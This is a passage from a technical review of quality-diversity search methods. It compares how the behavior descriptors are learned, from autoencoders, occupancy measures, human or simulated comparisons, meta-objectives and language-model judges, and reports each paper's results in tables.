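In the navigation task, the solver repeatedly picked the gait that would bring the robot closest to a target about five metres away. RUDA's archives needed fewer steps to reach the targets than AURORA's, though a hand-coded descriptor of final position did best. The solver walked most of the way quickly and then corrected the robot's position, so RUDA's archives came to contain many gaits that covered a lot of ground and many that made tiny adjustments, although nobody had specified that combination.

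In the second task, the robot had to move forward quickly, and the solver returned the ten gaits that went farthest. RUDA outperformed both AURORA and the hand-coded version, although those two had a fitness function and RUDA did not. However, the solver's selection by distance effectively served as an objective.

In the third, the robot had to end up on its back, so the solver returned the ten solutions that came closest. RUDA's solutions were closer to the desired position on average than AURORA's. Solutions that leave the robot on its back would waste space in a navigation archive, but the user wanted them here, and the two cases could not have been distinguished from the sensor data.

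Focusing on a task reduced variety. In the navigation task, AURORA's archives contained more varied patterns of foot contact than RUDA's, and RUDA's contained more than the hand-coded archives. In the forward task, RUDA covered fewer patterns overall but more among the gaits that travelled at least 1.4 metres. (The next section covers descriptors fitted to a stated goal, including how they compare with AURORA.)

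### AutoQD and visits to states

A picture or a list of positions always leaves something out. In *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, who also developed Soft QD, start from a description that in theory leaves out nothing about a controller. They treat the controller as a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, and record how often it visits each combination of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t), summed over all steps t.

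The number γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. With their value of 0.999, step 1,000 of the trial counts about 37% as much as the first step. This record is called the policy's occupancy measure. Under standard assumptions, including that the policy can observe the full state, different policies always have different occupancy measures.

AutoQD turns these records into a descriptor in several stages:

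1. Run the policy five times. Convert the state and action at each step into 100 numbers, each the cosine of a random weighted sum of the state and action variables.
2. Average these numbers over all steps, with the same weights as in the formula.
3. Apply principal component analysis to the averages of all policies in the archive, giving fitter policies more weight, and keep four numbers per policy.
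4. Rescale the four numbers so that most values lie between −1 and 1, and divide each axis into ten bands.

AutoQD repeats the last two stages five times during a 500-round search. The random cosines make distances easy to calculate. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between two policies' averages approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard way to quantify how much the policies' occupancy measures differ. The chance of an error of a given size falls exponentially as the numbers of runs and cosines grow.

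The AutoQD paper compares AutoQD with other methods on six simulated robots, with three runs each. The table shows QD-scores, in tens of thousands, measured on a hand-coded grid. The grid recorded foot contact for every robot except Swimmer.

| Robot | AutoQD | Hand-coded descriptor | AURORA, last state only | AURORA, full trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 | 182.6 | 5.6 | 19.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
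| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 10.3 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 13.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

AutoQD beat the hand-coded search for all six robots when both were scored on the hand-coded descriptor. Part of the gap comes from the size of the archives. Every archive had ten bands per axis. For BipedalWalker, the hand-coded descriptor had one axis for each of the two feet, so its archive could hold at most 100 policies. AutoQD's archive had 10,000 cells, and its policies filled 332 cells of the finer grid used for scoring, which is more than 100 policies could fill.

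This doesn't explain the result for Ant. Ant has four feet, so its hand-coded archive also had 10,000 cells, but AutoQD's policies filled about twice as many cells of the scoring grid (2,046 against 918). The learned descriptor may have guided the search better. Similarly, in the hardest maze tested by Pugh, Soros and Stanley, searching by final position found more variety in direction than searching by direction did.

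The two AURORA columns show how much the time window matters. The last state of a trial contains little information about a gait, and the version that encoded whole trajectories did better than the one that encoded only the last state on every robot except HalfCheetah, where the two did equally well.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also compared the collections by Vendi Score, which estimates the number of distinct solutions. AutoQD scored lower than AURORA on HalfCheetah (5.3 to 5.8) and lower than the hand-coded search on Walker2d (8.4 to 10.2), even though the score measured similarity with the same kind of random cosines that AutoQD uses, which might be expected to favor AutoQD.

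In AutoQD, the researchers watched the robots and found that many HalfCheetah policies slid slowly along the ground with slightly different joint movements. On Walker2d, the descriptor overemphasized the foot joints and missed "interesting behavioral variations" such as lifting the whole leg. The occupancy measure had included the movements of the whole body, but the researchers learned which differences were worth having by watching the robots.

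Another test used no descriptors. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis changed the friction or mass in the BipedalWalker simulation and measured how well the best policy from each collection performed across the range of changes.

| Method | Friction changed | Mass changed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 1,430 | 296 |
| AURORA, last state only | 1,309 | 261 |
| AURORA, full trajectory | 1,226 | 272 |
| DvD-ES, which trains only ten policies | 1,204 | 114 |
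| Hand-coded descriptor | 30 | 13 |

AutoQD did best under changes in both friction and mass, but its lead over AURORA was about 9% in each case. The hand-coded search's very low scores are weak evidence of how well it adapts, because its best policy had earned only 7 points even on the unchanged robot, compared with 239 for AutoQD's best. The result for DvD-ES suggests that a few good policies can handle changes in friction almost as well as thousands of varied ones, though not changes in mass.

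### What the state and the kernel assume

The occupancy measure can tell any two policies apart, but it doesn't determine how different they are. For that, AutoQD needs a measure of similarity between two moments in a trial. It uses a Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where x and y list the state and action variables at each moment. The similarity is 1 for identical moments and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ, which Hedayatian and Nikolaidis set to the square root of the number of variables, controls how quickly it falls.

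For a robot with 20 variables, σ² is 20. Two moments that differ by 1 in every variable have a similarity of 0.61. If they differ by 1 in a single variable, such as the angle of one knee, the similarity is 0.98, so a user who cares mainly about that knee would want a different kernel.

The similarity also depends on the list of variables. If the simulator's designer had included five knee sensors that all gave the same reading, there would be 24 variables, and the same knee movement would change five of them. The similarity would fall to 0.90, although the robot's movement would be the same.

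AutoQD also rescales the state variables by their observed values. This keeps variables with large values from dominating, but it gives a joint that hardly moves about as much influence as one that swings widely. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis acknowledge that the kernel width affects which differences the descriptor captures, and suggest adjusting it during the search.

When fitter policies get more weight in the principal component analysis, fitness helps determine which differences count, as well as which solution is kept in each cell. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis warn that this could make the search collect many variations of a safe but mediocre behavior, such as standing without falling. When they removed the weighting on Walker2d, the results hardly changed over eight runs, so the effect may be small in practice.

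### Learning the cells

AURORA's archive has no grid, and AutoQD divides its learned space into equal bands. Vector Quantized-Elites, the method of Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, learns the cells along with the descriptor. Its autoencoder contains a "codebook", a fixed number of points in the space of codes, and replaces each code with the nearest point. Training moves the points towards the codes that occur in practice. Each point is the center of a cell, and the search then proceeds as in MAP-Elites.

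Learned descriptors help most when the user doesn't know which behaviors are possible. In CVT-MAP-Elites, Vassiliades and colleagues had to use their knowledge of how far a robot can move in one step to place the cells sensibly. Vector Quantized-Elites learns this from trials.

Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis tested Vector Quantized-Elites on a mobile robot in an open area and in an L-shaped maze, with ten runs each. In the open area, ordinary MAP-Elites with the robot's position as its descriptor had the best QD-score, and both methods reached nearly all of the area. In the maze, some of MAP-Elites' cells corresponded to places the robot could not reach. Vector Quantized-Elites covered much more of the maze and had the best QD-score.

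The same pattern appeared with a robot arm that had to reach one point in many postures. MAP-Elites and Vector Quantized-Elites had identical coverage when all the joints worked, but Vector Quantized-Elites did better when some joints were restricted. The researchers call this result "highly predictable", because setting up a suitable grid for MAP-Elites would have required knowing about the restrictions.

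Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis describe the method as free of prior knowledge about the task. That is fair for the limits of behavior space, but they still chose the input, using a picture of the robot's last position in the mobile-robot task and joint angles in the arm task. They also set the number of cells (2,000 for the mobile robot and 400 for the arm) and the length of the code. The mobile robot's code had two numbers, the same number needed to specify a position on a floor. They scored the archives on hand-coded grids, built from positions in the mobile-robot task and from a million calculated postures in the arm task.

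Their comparison also raises doubts about how reliably AURORA works. They could not reproduce its published maze results exactly, even with the published settings and after contacting the researchers. In their tests, every method except plain AURORA covered nearly all of the open area. AURORA did much better once they limited the range of the codes and let early solutions into the archive without competing on fitness.

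### Learning the space to search

Bendib and colleagues instead use a learned space for the search itself. They start with a behavioral foundation model, a network trained without rewards on a large set of recorded movements. Once trained, the model produces a particular behavior when given a list of 50 numbers. MAP-Elites searches over these 50 numbers rather than the roughly 20,000 weights of an ordinary controller.

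Searches with the foundation model did well on hard tasks, in which a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze or an arm had to move a cube. Every method that searched over controller weights ended with a QD-score near zero on these tasks. Even 10,000 random lists of 50 numbers gave more varied behavior than 10,000 random controllers.

The model learns the encoding, not the descriptor. The archive is an ordinary grid of 50 by 50 cells, with axes such as the robot's position in the maze. Bendib and colleagues assume that the fitness function and the descriptor are given, as in standard quality-diversity search.

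People also choose which recorded movements to train the model on. Models trained on random exploration led to better archives than models trained on expert demonstrations, which cover a narrower range of behavior. The model stays fixed during the search, so a behavior it cannot produce will never enter the archive, even if the grid has an empty cell for it.

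## Descriptors fitted to a stated goal or to human judgments

An encoder trained only on sensor readings gets no information about the archive's purpose. In some methods, people supply this information explicitly, as tasks to solve, a score for the finished archive, comparisons between solutions, or labelled categories, and the algorithm derives a descriptor from it. Descriptors derived from tasks and scores have improved results in mazes and on simulated robots. The evidence for human comparisons is weaker, because in most of the experiments a program with a hand-coded descriptor made the comparisons instead of people.

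### Learning from mazes already solved

Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2016), in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, learned a measure of behavior from one set of mazes for use in others. Their simulated robots moved on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each robot had ten yes-or-no sensors, six for nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal, and could turn left, turn right or step forward.

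They began with a long, generic description of behavior. For each combination of sensor readings s and each action a, it records

b(s, a) = times the robot took action a with readings s / times it had readings s.

If the robot never had those readings, the entry is 1/3, as though it had picked among the three actions at random.

Meyerson and colleagues then ran novelty search with this description on training mazes. Whenever a run solved its maze within 10,000 trials, they saved the behavior of the first robot in the run and of the robot that reached the goal. From these records they calculated a weight for each entry k:

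wₖ = average of |sₖ − īₖ|⁸ over all successful robots,

where sₖ is the entry for a successful robot and īₖ is the average entry for the first robots. In new mazes, novelty search multiplies every entry by its weight before measuring distances. The power of eight makes the weights very uneven. If successful robots differ from the first ones by 0.5 in one entry and by 0.25 in another, the first entry gets 256 times the weight.

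They tested the learned measure in six kinds of maze, with 5,000 new mazes of each kind for almost every method. Search with this measure solved more mazes of every kind than any alternative. The alternatives included selection for the objective and novelty search based on the robot's final position, a record of its actions, or the unweighted description. A second learned version, which weighted entries by how much they varied among successful robots, always did worse than the first.

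The lead was largest in mazes with a forest outside and outer walls missing, where robots could wander among trees and had six extra sensors to detect them. Removing the walls had also badly hurt novelty search in Lehman and Stanley's experiment. The learned measure performed best in these open mazes when its training mazes were closed. The tree sensors never fire inside a closed maze, so every entry that involves a tree stays at 1/3 for all robots and gets a weight of zero. A robot in an open maze therefore earns no novelty for reacting to trees in a new way.

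The choice of training mazes therefore determined what the measure left out. Leaving out the trees helped here because they were a distraction. If a later task required a robot to follow a row of trees to the goal, the same measure would give it no credit for learning to do so.

Kistemaker and Whiteson concluded that a good measure of behavior depends on knowledge connected to fitness. Meyerson and colleagues get this knowledge from earlier successes. Eight of the ten entries with the largest weights describe moves that help a robot get around a misleading dead end. Nine of the ten with the smallest nonzero weights describe moves that never occur on a shortest route to the goal. But the method can learn only from mazes that a search using the generic description already solves, so it doesn't help if that search always fails.

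### An outer search for the descriptor

Bossens and Tarapore (2021), in *Quality-Diversity Meta-Evolution*, let the user state a goal as a score for the whole archive, called a meta-objective. Their method, QD-Meta, runs MAP-Elites inside a second search that adjusts the descriptor.

For a simulated six-legged robot, they used either of two sets of base measurements. One set contained 15 hand-made features: the robot's velocity in three directions, six measures of how often its body tilted or turned, and each leg's contact time. The other contained 50 numbers for the robot's position and orientation at ten moments. A small neural network compresses either set into the four numbers of the descriptor, and QD-Meta searches for good settings of this network:

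1. Draw ten sets of network weights. Each defines a different descriptor.
2. For each descriptor, sort a database of up to 500,000 earlier solutions into cells, then run MAP-Elites for a number of rounds.
3. Score each of the ten archives on the meta-objective.
4. Adjust the draw so that the next ten sets resemble the ones behind the best archives.

The database stores each solution's base measurements and fitness, so the second step can test a new descriptor on old gaits without simulating them again.

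Fitness was the distance an undamaged robot covered on flat ground in five seconds. The first meta-objective was the average distance that the archive's gaits covered with a damaged leg:

F = (1/12n) · Σ distance, summed over n gaits, 2 kinds of damage and 6 legs.

The researchers used four kinds of damage: a missing leg, a shortened leg, a stuck joint and a limp joint. Each run trained on two of them, and the test used kinds that run had not seen. A second meta-objective replaced the damage with five obstacle courses, drawn from a list that included stairs, rubble and a ditch. The table gives the average distance with unseen kinds of damage, followed by the standard deviation over four runs.

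| Method | Base measurements | Meta-objective | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QD-Meta | Hand-made features | Obstacles | 4.78 ± 0.88 |
| QD-Meta | Hand-made features | Leg damage | 4.49 ± 0.99 |
| QD-Meta | Trajectory | Leg damage | 4.19 ± 0.66 |
| QD-Meta | Trajectory | Obstacles | 4.06 ± 0.64 |
| CVT-MAP-Elites | Trajectory | None | 3.42 ± 0.24 |
| AURORA | Trajectory | None | 3.40 ± 0.11 |

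All four versions of QD-Meta beat both rival methods. However, the two best versions used hand-made features, including the leg-contact times from the original damage-recovery study, while the rival methods used only trajectories. When every method used trajectories, QD-Meta's lead shrank from about 1.4 m to between 0.6 and 0.8 m. With only four runs each and large deviations, the ranking among the four versions could easily be due to chance.

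The version trained on obstacles performed best with damaged legs. Bossens and Tarapore watched videos of the gaits and suggest that training on damage produced specialists. Some of these gaits held one leg in the air as if it were already broken, which works well if that leg breaks but is shaky otherwise. Training on obstacles produced jumpier gaits that they think are more widely useful.

The distances support this explanation only in part. With hand-made features, the damage-trained archives' distance fell by 2.3 m from the familiar to the unfamiliar kinds of damage. But the obstacle-trained archives' distance fell by 2.1 m between the same two groups, although they had trained on neither, so most of the drop was probably due to the second group being harder. With trajectories, the difference was clearer, with a drop of 2.7 m for the damage-trained archives and 1.0 m for the obstacle-trained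 ones.

### Averages and small archives

The distances in the table are averages over every gait in an archive. QD-Meta's archives ended with about 100 gaits, while AURORA's and CVT-MAP-Elites's ended with 3,000 to 4,000. A damaged robot needs one good gait, which a high average doesn't guarantee. For example, an archive of 100 gaits that all cover 4.8 m has a better average than an archive of 3,000 gaits that average 3.4 m, but the larger archive could include a gait that covers 6 m.

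Bossens and Tarapore also let the robot try up to 50 gaits at random. With QD-Meta's archives, the robot needed only a few tries to get close to the archive's best result. These archives did not always contain the best gait overall, because a large archive of mostly poor gaits can still contain an excellent one.

The archives shrank because the meta-objective was an average. A descriptor can raise the average by putting mediocre gaits in the same cells as good ones, so that MAP-Elites discards the mediocre ones. In another experiment, on a mathematical function with many peaks, Bossens and Tarapore summed the solutions' scores instead, which rewards larger archives, and the archives grew to about 10,000 solutions. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the choice between a sum and an average affects how much variety QD-Meta keeps.

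Small archives have advantages. A person can inspect 100 gaits before using any of them, and a robot that picks one at random is unlikely to get a terrible gait. But a user who specifies an average may not realize that this number also sets the archive's size.

QD-Meta's outer search optimizes a single score, so it is itself vulnerable to deception. Mainly for this reason, Bossens and Tarapore raised the number of descriptors per round from five to ten. A version that tried one descriptor at a time reached about half the score of the others on the mathematical function.

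### Asking which solutions are more alike

Sometimes a user can't write down a score for the archive either, but can tell when two solutions look alike. Two research groups released methods based on such judgments within days of each other in October 2023. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced QDHF, and *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025, the later journal version) describes DivHF. Both methods borrow from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's comparisons which answers they prefer. In these methods, the encoder learns which solutions people consider similar.

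In QDHF, a judge sees a reference solution and two others, and picks the one that is more like the reference. If the judge picks the second solution over the third, the loss for that judgment is

L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the encoder's codes, D is distance and m is a fixed margin. Suppose m is 0.5, the second solution is 0.8 from the reference and the third is 1.0 away. The loss is 0.3, and training changes the encoder to widen the gap between the two distances from 0.2 to 0.5. After that the loss is zero, and this judgment has no further effect.

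In DivHF, the judge sees three solutions and picks both the most similar pair and the most different pair. If these are solutions 1 and 2 and solutions 1 and 3, the model's probability for the judge's answer is

P = exp(λs₁₂) / (exp(λs₁₂) + exp(λs₁₃)),

where s is the similarity of two codes and λ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probability. The loss is −log P. With λ at 5 and similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, P is 0.88, and training pushes it towards 1.

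The earlier example of four gaits shows how such an answer can favor a descriptor even though the judge never names a measurement. Suppose a judge has to decide whether gait B or gait C is more like gait A. B differs from A by 0.1 in contact time and 0.6 in body roll, while C differs by 0.6 in contact time and 0.1 in body roll. A judge who watches the legs picks B, and one who watches the body picks C. Many answers like the first would train the encoder to separate gaits by leg use, and the archive would probably keep C, the gait that survives a broken leg. With many answers like the second, the archive would probably lose C.

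If QDHF receives both answers, their losses add up to at least 2m, and placing the codes for B and C at equal distances from A's reaches that minimum. The encoder then represents B and C as equally similar to A, which contradicts both judges' answers. Wang and colleagues leave differences in people's preferences to future work.

### Simulated judges

In the robot experiments, programs made the judgments instead of people. Ding and colleagues' program produced 1,000 judgments for a robot arm with ten joints by comparing hand positions, and 200 for a robot in a maze by comparing final positions. Wang and colleagues used 25,000 sets of three trials by simulated robots, and their program compared how long each foot had touched the ground.

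Simulated judges let researchers measure how well the encoder recovers a known descriptor. But each of these tests used a descriptor that someone had already written, and the methods are meant for users who can't write one.

Ding and colleagues' encoder also had an easy task, because it only had to find the right weights for its inputs. For the arm, the input was a list of 20 sines and cosines, and the hand's position is a weighted sum of them. For the maze, the input was the robot's position at every step, and the judge used the last position as its descriptor.

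The next table gives QD-scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, computed on a grid of the judge's own descriptor. Each task has two columns: one counts every solution the search found, and the other counts only those kept in its final archive. The AURORA row shows the best of four variants in each column.

| Source of the descriptor | Arm, all found | Arm, archive | Maze, all found | Maze, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
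| AURORA | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| QDHF, all judgments at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF, judgments during the search | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Hand-coded | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Ding and colleagues say that QDHF closely matches the hand-coded search, which is true of the solutions it found but much less true of the archive the user receives. In the maze, QDHF's archive scored about half as much as the hand-coded one and no more than AURORA's. The search had found robots that reached the right places but had then discarded many of them.

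The timing of the judgments mattered for the arm because judgments collected at the start cover only random solutions, and the search soon moves on to better ones. QDHF therefore spread the same number of judgments over four batches, the last halfway through the run, and retrained the encoder after each batch.

Ding and colleagues also reversed some of the arm judgments at random. With 5% reversed, the archive's score hardly changed. With 10%, it fell from 56.4 to 44.5, and with 20%, to 35.4. Real people's errors are likely to be less random. Someone who never notices the feet would make the same kind of error repeatedly, and the encoder would learn to leave the feet out of its descriptors.

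Wang and colleagues tested whether their encoder could pick both the most similar and the most different pair in new sets of three, where a random guess succeeds one time in six. They compared it with an autoencoder trained without judgments. The QD-scores are in thousands and are measured on a grid of foot-contact times.

| Robot | Accuracy, autoencoder | Accuracy, DivHF | QD-score, autoencoder | QD-score, DivHF | QD-score, hand-coded |
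|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17.1% | 56.3% | 749 | 853 | 2,550 |
| Walker2D | 24.6% | 65.5% | 210 | 354 | 700 |
| Ant | 36.5% | 71.9% | 26 | 279 | 797 |
| Humanoid | 25.1% | 31.2% | 289 | 350 | 725 |

The judgments improved both accuracy and QD-score for all four robots. Searching with the hand-coded descriptor gave two to three times the QD-score, so even 25,000 error-free answers were not enough to fully recover a measure that can be stated in one sentence. Higher accuracy also didn't always lead to better archives. On HalfCheetah, a simplified version of DivHF agreed with the judge only 34.7% of the time but had a QD-score of 1,368 thousand.

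If a person took ten seconds to judge each set of three, 25,000 sets would take about 69 hours. Wang and colleagues list the number of questions as a limitation of their method.

### People's judgments of pictures

In their experiment with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from a text prompt, Ding and colleagues used human judgments indirectly. They took 10,000 comparisons from DreamSim, a model that predicts which pictures people will find similar. DreamSim was trained on 20,000 sets of three pictures that people had labelled.

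Fitness was CLIP's measure of how well a picture matched the prompt. The encoder reduced CLIP's 512 features to two numbers. For each prompt, QDHF generated 2,000 pictures to fill an archive of up to 400. The baseline generated 2,000 at random and kept the 400 that matched the prompt best.

Then people compared samples from the two sets, with 50 answers for each of 100 prompts. They found QDHF's pictures more diverse in 66.7% of cases and the baseline's in 24.8%, and they preferred QDHF's pictures by 58.4% to 31.9%. This is the best evidence that a descriptor learned from comparisons can produce variety that people notice. Some of the gap may come from how the final pictures were chosen, because the baseline selected only for the match with the prompt. A baseline that picked 400 varied pictures from its 2,000 would have been a stricter test.

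For the prompt "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars", most people found QDHF's pictures more diverse, but more than half preferred the other set. Ding and colleagues report that people may sometimes want pictures that stay closer to the subject. A model of what people find different doesn't measure how much difference they want.

For a prompt about an urban downtown, QDHF produced day and night scenes but little other variety. Ding and colleagues think DreamSim probably generalizes poorly to cityscapes. The variety in this archive depended on which pictures other people had labelled for an earlier project.

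### Image categories as cells

A search for new pictures that compares pixels could collect random static indefinitely, because two screens of static differ in almost every pixel. The Innovation Engine, an earlier idea from 2015, addresses this by taking its descriptor from labels that people had given to photographs.

*Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) describes a method that classifies each generated picture with a neural network trained to recognize the object categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The predicted category is the descriptor, and the network's confidence in that prediction is the fitness. The archive therefore holds, for each category, the picture classified with the most confidence.

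*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes using MAP-Elites to evolve pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet categories at once. Some of the resulting pictures were unrecognizable to people, although the network classified them with more than 99.6% confidence. An archive can therefore be full of high-scoring pictures but contain few that a person would accept as examples of their categories.

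The list of categories also determines each subject's share of the archive. If a list of 1,000 categories includes 100 breeds of dog, dogs get a tenth of the cells. Nobody chose these proportions for a search for new pictures, though they may be reasonable for a test of object recognition.

Clune, one of the idea's originators, wanted to avoid using the labels. Vice's *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations* reported that he thought a real breakthrough would come from networks that learn from unlabelled data. AURORA later did this for robots.

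### From axes to examples

These methods require less of the user than hand-coding a descriptor. A judge can recognize similar gaits without explaining the similarity, and a QD-Meta user can say what a good archive achieves without specifying which measurements lead to it. This is most useful for domains such as pictures, where people easily see differences but would struggle to write a formula for them.

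Fitting a descriptor this way makes it harder to know what it measures. If an archive's axes are foot-contact times, any reader can see that body roll is missing. A trained encoder's axes have no names, so people have to guess their meaning from the results. In QDHF's pictures of a bear in a national park, as the bear got smaller along one axis, the landscape also changed from land to water. Meyerson and colleagues could interpret their weights more easily because each weight belonged to a readable combination of sensors and action.

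Examples also provide little information about solutions unlike those in the training data. A formula for contact time applies to any gait, including a new one. An encoder trained on comparisons of walking robots will also produce a code for a rolling robot, but its training data includes no judgments of what a rolling robot resembles.

How a user corrects a descriptor also depends on how it was made. A user who wants more variety in body roll can add it to a hand-coded descriptor. With a descriptor learned from comparisons, the user has to find or collect judgments that depended on body roll, retrain the encoder, and check that it now represents body roll. With QD-Meta, the user has to think of a test that only a set of gaits with varied body roll would pass.

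## Descriptors written or judged by language models

A user can describe a task or a kind of variety to a language model instead of writing code or collecting comparisons. Researchers have used language models to write descriptor code, to place texts on axes that people named, and to judge whether a new task is interesting without using any axes. These methods improved searches in robotics, creative writing and games. On named axes such as happy versus tragic endings, a model agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. There is much less evidence on whether a model would choose the same axes as people.

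Language models also write the candidate programs in searches for new algorithms and mathematical constructions. In the systems whose developers have published how their archives work, people chose the axes, which are mostly simple features of the code, such as its length.

### Descriptor code from a task description

Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, gave GPT-4o a short task for a simulated robot arm, such as "Grasp the mug", and used the code it wrote to set up the search:

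1. GPT-4o writes a test for success and three possible fitness functions.
2. It proposes four moments in a trial and writes code to find each one. For the mug, these were the start, the gripper's first contact with the mug, the mug's first moment off the table, and the end.
3. It proposes four quantities to measure. For the mug, these were the gripper's position, the gripper's orientation, the mug's position, and a pair of yes-or-no readings of what the mug is touching.
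4. A program combines every moment with every quantity, which gives 16 descriptors, and the search keeps a separate grid for each.
5. After a short run with each fitness function, the search continues with the one that has produced the most successes.

Every new motion competes for a cell in all 16 grids, and every grid supplies parents, so a poor descriptor does little harm. For example, the mug's starting position is presumably the same in every trial, so the grid for that descriptor would hold one motion while the others filled up.

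The experiments compared this method with two other searches, one using a hand-written descriptor and one using a single descriptor from GPT-4o. Each search ran five times per task, for 50 generations each time. The table gives the average number of successful motions in the archive, followed by the number of cells those motions reached on a grid of the hand-written descriptor.

| Task | Hand-written descriptor | Search with the hand-written descriptor | One descriptor from GPT-4o | 16 descriptors from GPT-4o |
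|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | Gripper's position at first contact | 6 / 6 | 145 / 141 | 403 / 376 |
| Open a drawer | Gripper's starting position | 113 / 113 | 110 / 97 | 2,720 / 334 |
| Turn on a hot tap | How far the tap is open at the end | 85 / 85 | 7,932 / 85 | 13,492 / 85 |
| Slide a mug | Mug's final position on the table | 110 / 110 | 4,028 / 138 | 85,518 / 141 |

The archive sizes are hard to compare because 16 grids can hold far more motions than one. On the tap task, the search using the hand-written grid filled all 85 cells and could not store any more motions. Coverage of the hand-written grid is a fairer measure, and on it the 16 descriptors did better on three tasks and tied on the fourth. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 180 cells for the mug grasp.

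Garrabé and colleagues explain the poor results of the hand-written descriptors by distinguishing descriptors that describe solutions from descriptors that drive the search. The hand-written ones mostly describe how solutions differ in practice, and few early candidates have usable values on them. A motion that never touches the mug, for example, has no gripper position at first contact, so it can't be placed in that grid or become a parent for later candidates. GPT-4o's descriptors tend to include measurements that every motion has, so their grids fill quickly and provide parents from the start. The researchers expect the hand-written descriptors to overtake the inferred baseline in coverage in longer runs.

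This explanation fits the mug grasp well but the drawer less well, since every motion has a starting position. On the drawer task, the hand-written descriptor also did slightly better than the single descriptor from GPT-4o, so the large gain came from the rest of the method, which includes the additional grids and the choice among three fitness functions. The researchers did not test a search with many hand-written descriptors, because they knew of no established way to design one. Their results don't separate the benefit of having a language model write the descriptors from the benefit of having 16 of them.

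People still supplied the task, the simulator and the list of quantities the code could read: positions, orientations, contacts and joint movements. They also fixed the form of every solution: the gripper starts within a 20-centimeter cube around the object, closes, and moves in one straight line. They wrote the success tests and the scoring descriptors for the evaluation.

The prompt also gave the first contact between gripper and object as an example of an interesting moment, and the gripper's position as an example of a quantity. GPT-4o proposed both of these examples for the mug. Combined, they give the gripper's position at first contact, which is the descriptor the experts had written for scoring. One of the 16 grids therefore measured the same thing as the final score.

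### Placing texts on axes that people named

A person can ask for stories that range from romance to horror, but a formula that places a story on that range would be difficult to write. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used language models to measure such qualities. People chose the axes, and MAP-Elites ran much as usual, with one model writing new texts from stored examples and another scoring them.

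To place a story, the program prompts the second model to choose which of two labels fits, such as "romance" or "horror", and uses the probabilities of the two answers to set the story's position on the axis. It measures fitness similarly, with a prompt about whether the text is a good story about a spy and a politician. Other searches varied whether the ending was happy or tragic, or whether an opinion about eating vegetables was positive or negative.

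Equal steps in probability did not correspond to equal changes in the text, so Bradley and colleagues made the cells much narrower near the ends of the scale. One cell covers scores from 0.995 to 1, and another covers scores from 0.2 to 0.5. They chose this division after reading generated texts, because it better matched the changes people perceive. As in the earlier example of x and x², the scale determines how much of the archive each kind of solution gets.

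By the model's scores, the search had higher QD-scores than four simpler ways of generating texts, including one that kept only the best texts regardless of variety. To check those scores, six people rated five texts from each of 28 experiments without knowing which method had produced them. Each text had two raters. The raters were co-authors of the study and selected colleagues.

| Comparison of labels | Agreement |
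|---|---|
| Two people | 73% |
| The model and one person | 73% |
| The model and two people who agreed with each other | 82% |
| The model and two people who agreed on a label other than "neutral" | 95% |

This is good evidence that a language model can apply a named distinction roughly as people do. The ratings gave weaker evidence that the search itself was better. The search scored 0.772 on a QD-score calculated from human ratings, with a maximum of 1. Sampling repeatedly from one fixed prompt with three hand-written examples scored 0.767, and people rated the quality of those texts slightly higher (4.1 against 3.9 out of 5). But with five texts per set and only three labels, this test could hardly distinguish an archive with 20 filled cells from one with 10.

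When the search began without the hand-written examples, the QD-score based on the model's ratings was similar, but the score based on human ratings fell from 0.772 to 0.383. Human and model ratings of quality generally rose together, except among the texts the model rated highest, where the relationship disappeared. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings that raise the model's rating without improving the text.

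This problem was worse in a test where the researchers replaced the model's answers with a cruder measure, the distance between text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). The search filled its archive with near-copies of the phrase used to define a good text, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". When both versions of the search started from hand-written examples, people rated the texts selected with embeddings 1.7 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for those selected with the language model's answers.

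In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote and judged poems on a grid of five genres and five tones. A search that rewrote earlier poems had a QD-score of 130 out of a possible 250, while 200 poems requested without guidance scored 76. The search still missed some cells, including limericks, until the researchers added the desired genre and tone to each request. That version did about as well as asking for a poem of a randomly chosen genre and tone each time. GPT-4 could recognize and write the missing kinds of poem, but it did not produce the full range unless the requests named the genres and tones.

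### Judging what is interesting without axes

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. It argues that novelty and learnability are not enough, because endless tasks are new and learnable but pointless. An agent that learns whatever it can might spend all its time rearranging cutlery, for example. *OMNI* also argues that hand-written formulas for interestingness fail once an algorithm optimizes for them. It turns to a language model because the model has learned from text in which people describe what they find interesting or boring.

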